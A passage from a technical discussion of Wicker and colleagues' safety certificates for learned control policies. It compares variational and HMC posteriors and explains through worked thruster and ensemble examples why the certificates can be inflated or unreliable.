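| Synthesised, HMC | 0.789 | 94% |

For the learned policies, the variational certificate was almost twice as high as the HMC certificate. Wicker and colleagues attribute this to variational inference understating uncertainty, since its epistemic uncertainty was five to ten times lower than HMC's. The certificate bounds the probability of success under the learned model and its approximate posterior. A narrower posterior predicts a narrower range of next states, so it assigns less probability to hitting the obstacle, even if the real vehicle behaves the same.

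In the thruster example, this can reverse a decision. Suppose the untested command is unsafe only if it increases the velocity by 2 or more, and the engineer will run it only if the model gives at least a 90% probability that it is safe. Both methods predict a mean change of 0. The exact posterior has a total variance of 3, which puts the probability of safety at 87.6%, so she doesn't run the command. With mean-field inference, the total variance is 1.5 and the probability rises to 94.9%, so she runs it. Averaged over vehicles that follow her prior, the command is safe 87.6% of the time.

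The success rates in the table don't show which learned policy is safer. Wicker's group say in one passage that the simulated runs use the learned model, and in another that they use the real environment. Each policy was also trained with its own model, so the certificates differ because of the policies as well as the posteriors.

These certificates would be unreliable even with an exact posterior, because the method redraws the weights at every step. Suppose the vehicle must stay less than 10 from its starting point for ten steps, and we use the ensemble whose two members predict drifts of +1 and −1. The probability of success is 0 if each trajectory keeps the same member throughout, but 99.8% if the method redraws the member at every step.

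A policy with a low certificate isn't necessarily dangerous, because the calculation is deliberately pessimistic. For networks trained in the same way, the average bound was 0.811 with one hidden layer, 0.763 with two and 0.621 with three. Drawing more posterior samples for the three-layer network raised its bound to 0.867, with no change to the policy or the dynamics model.
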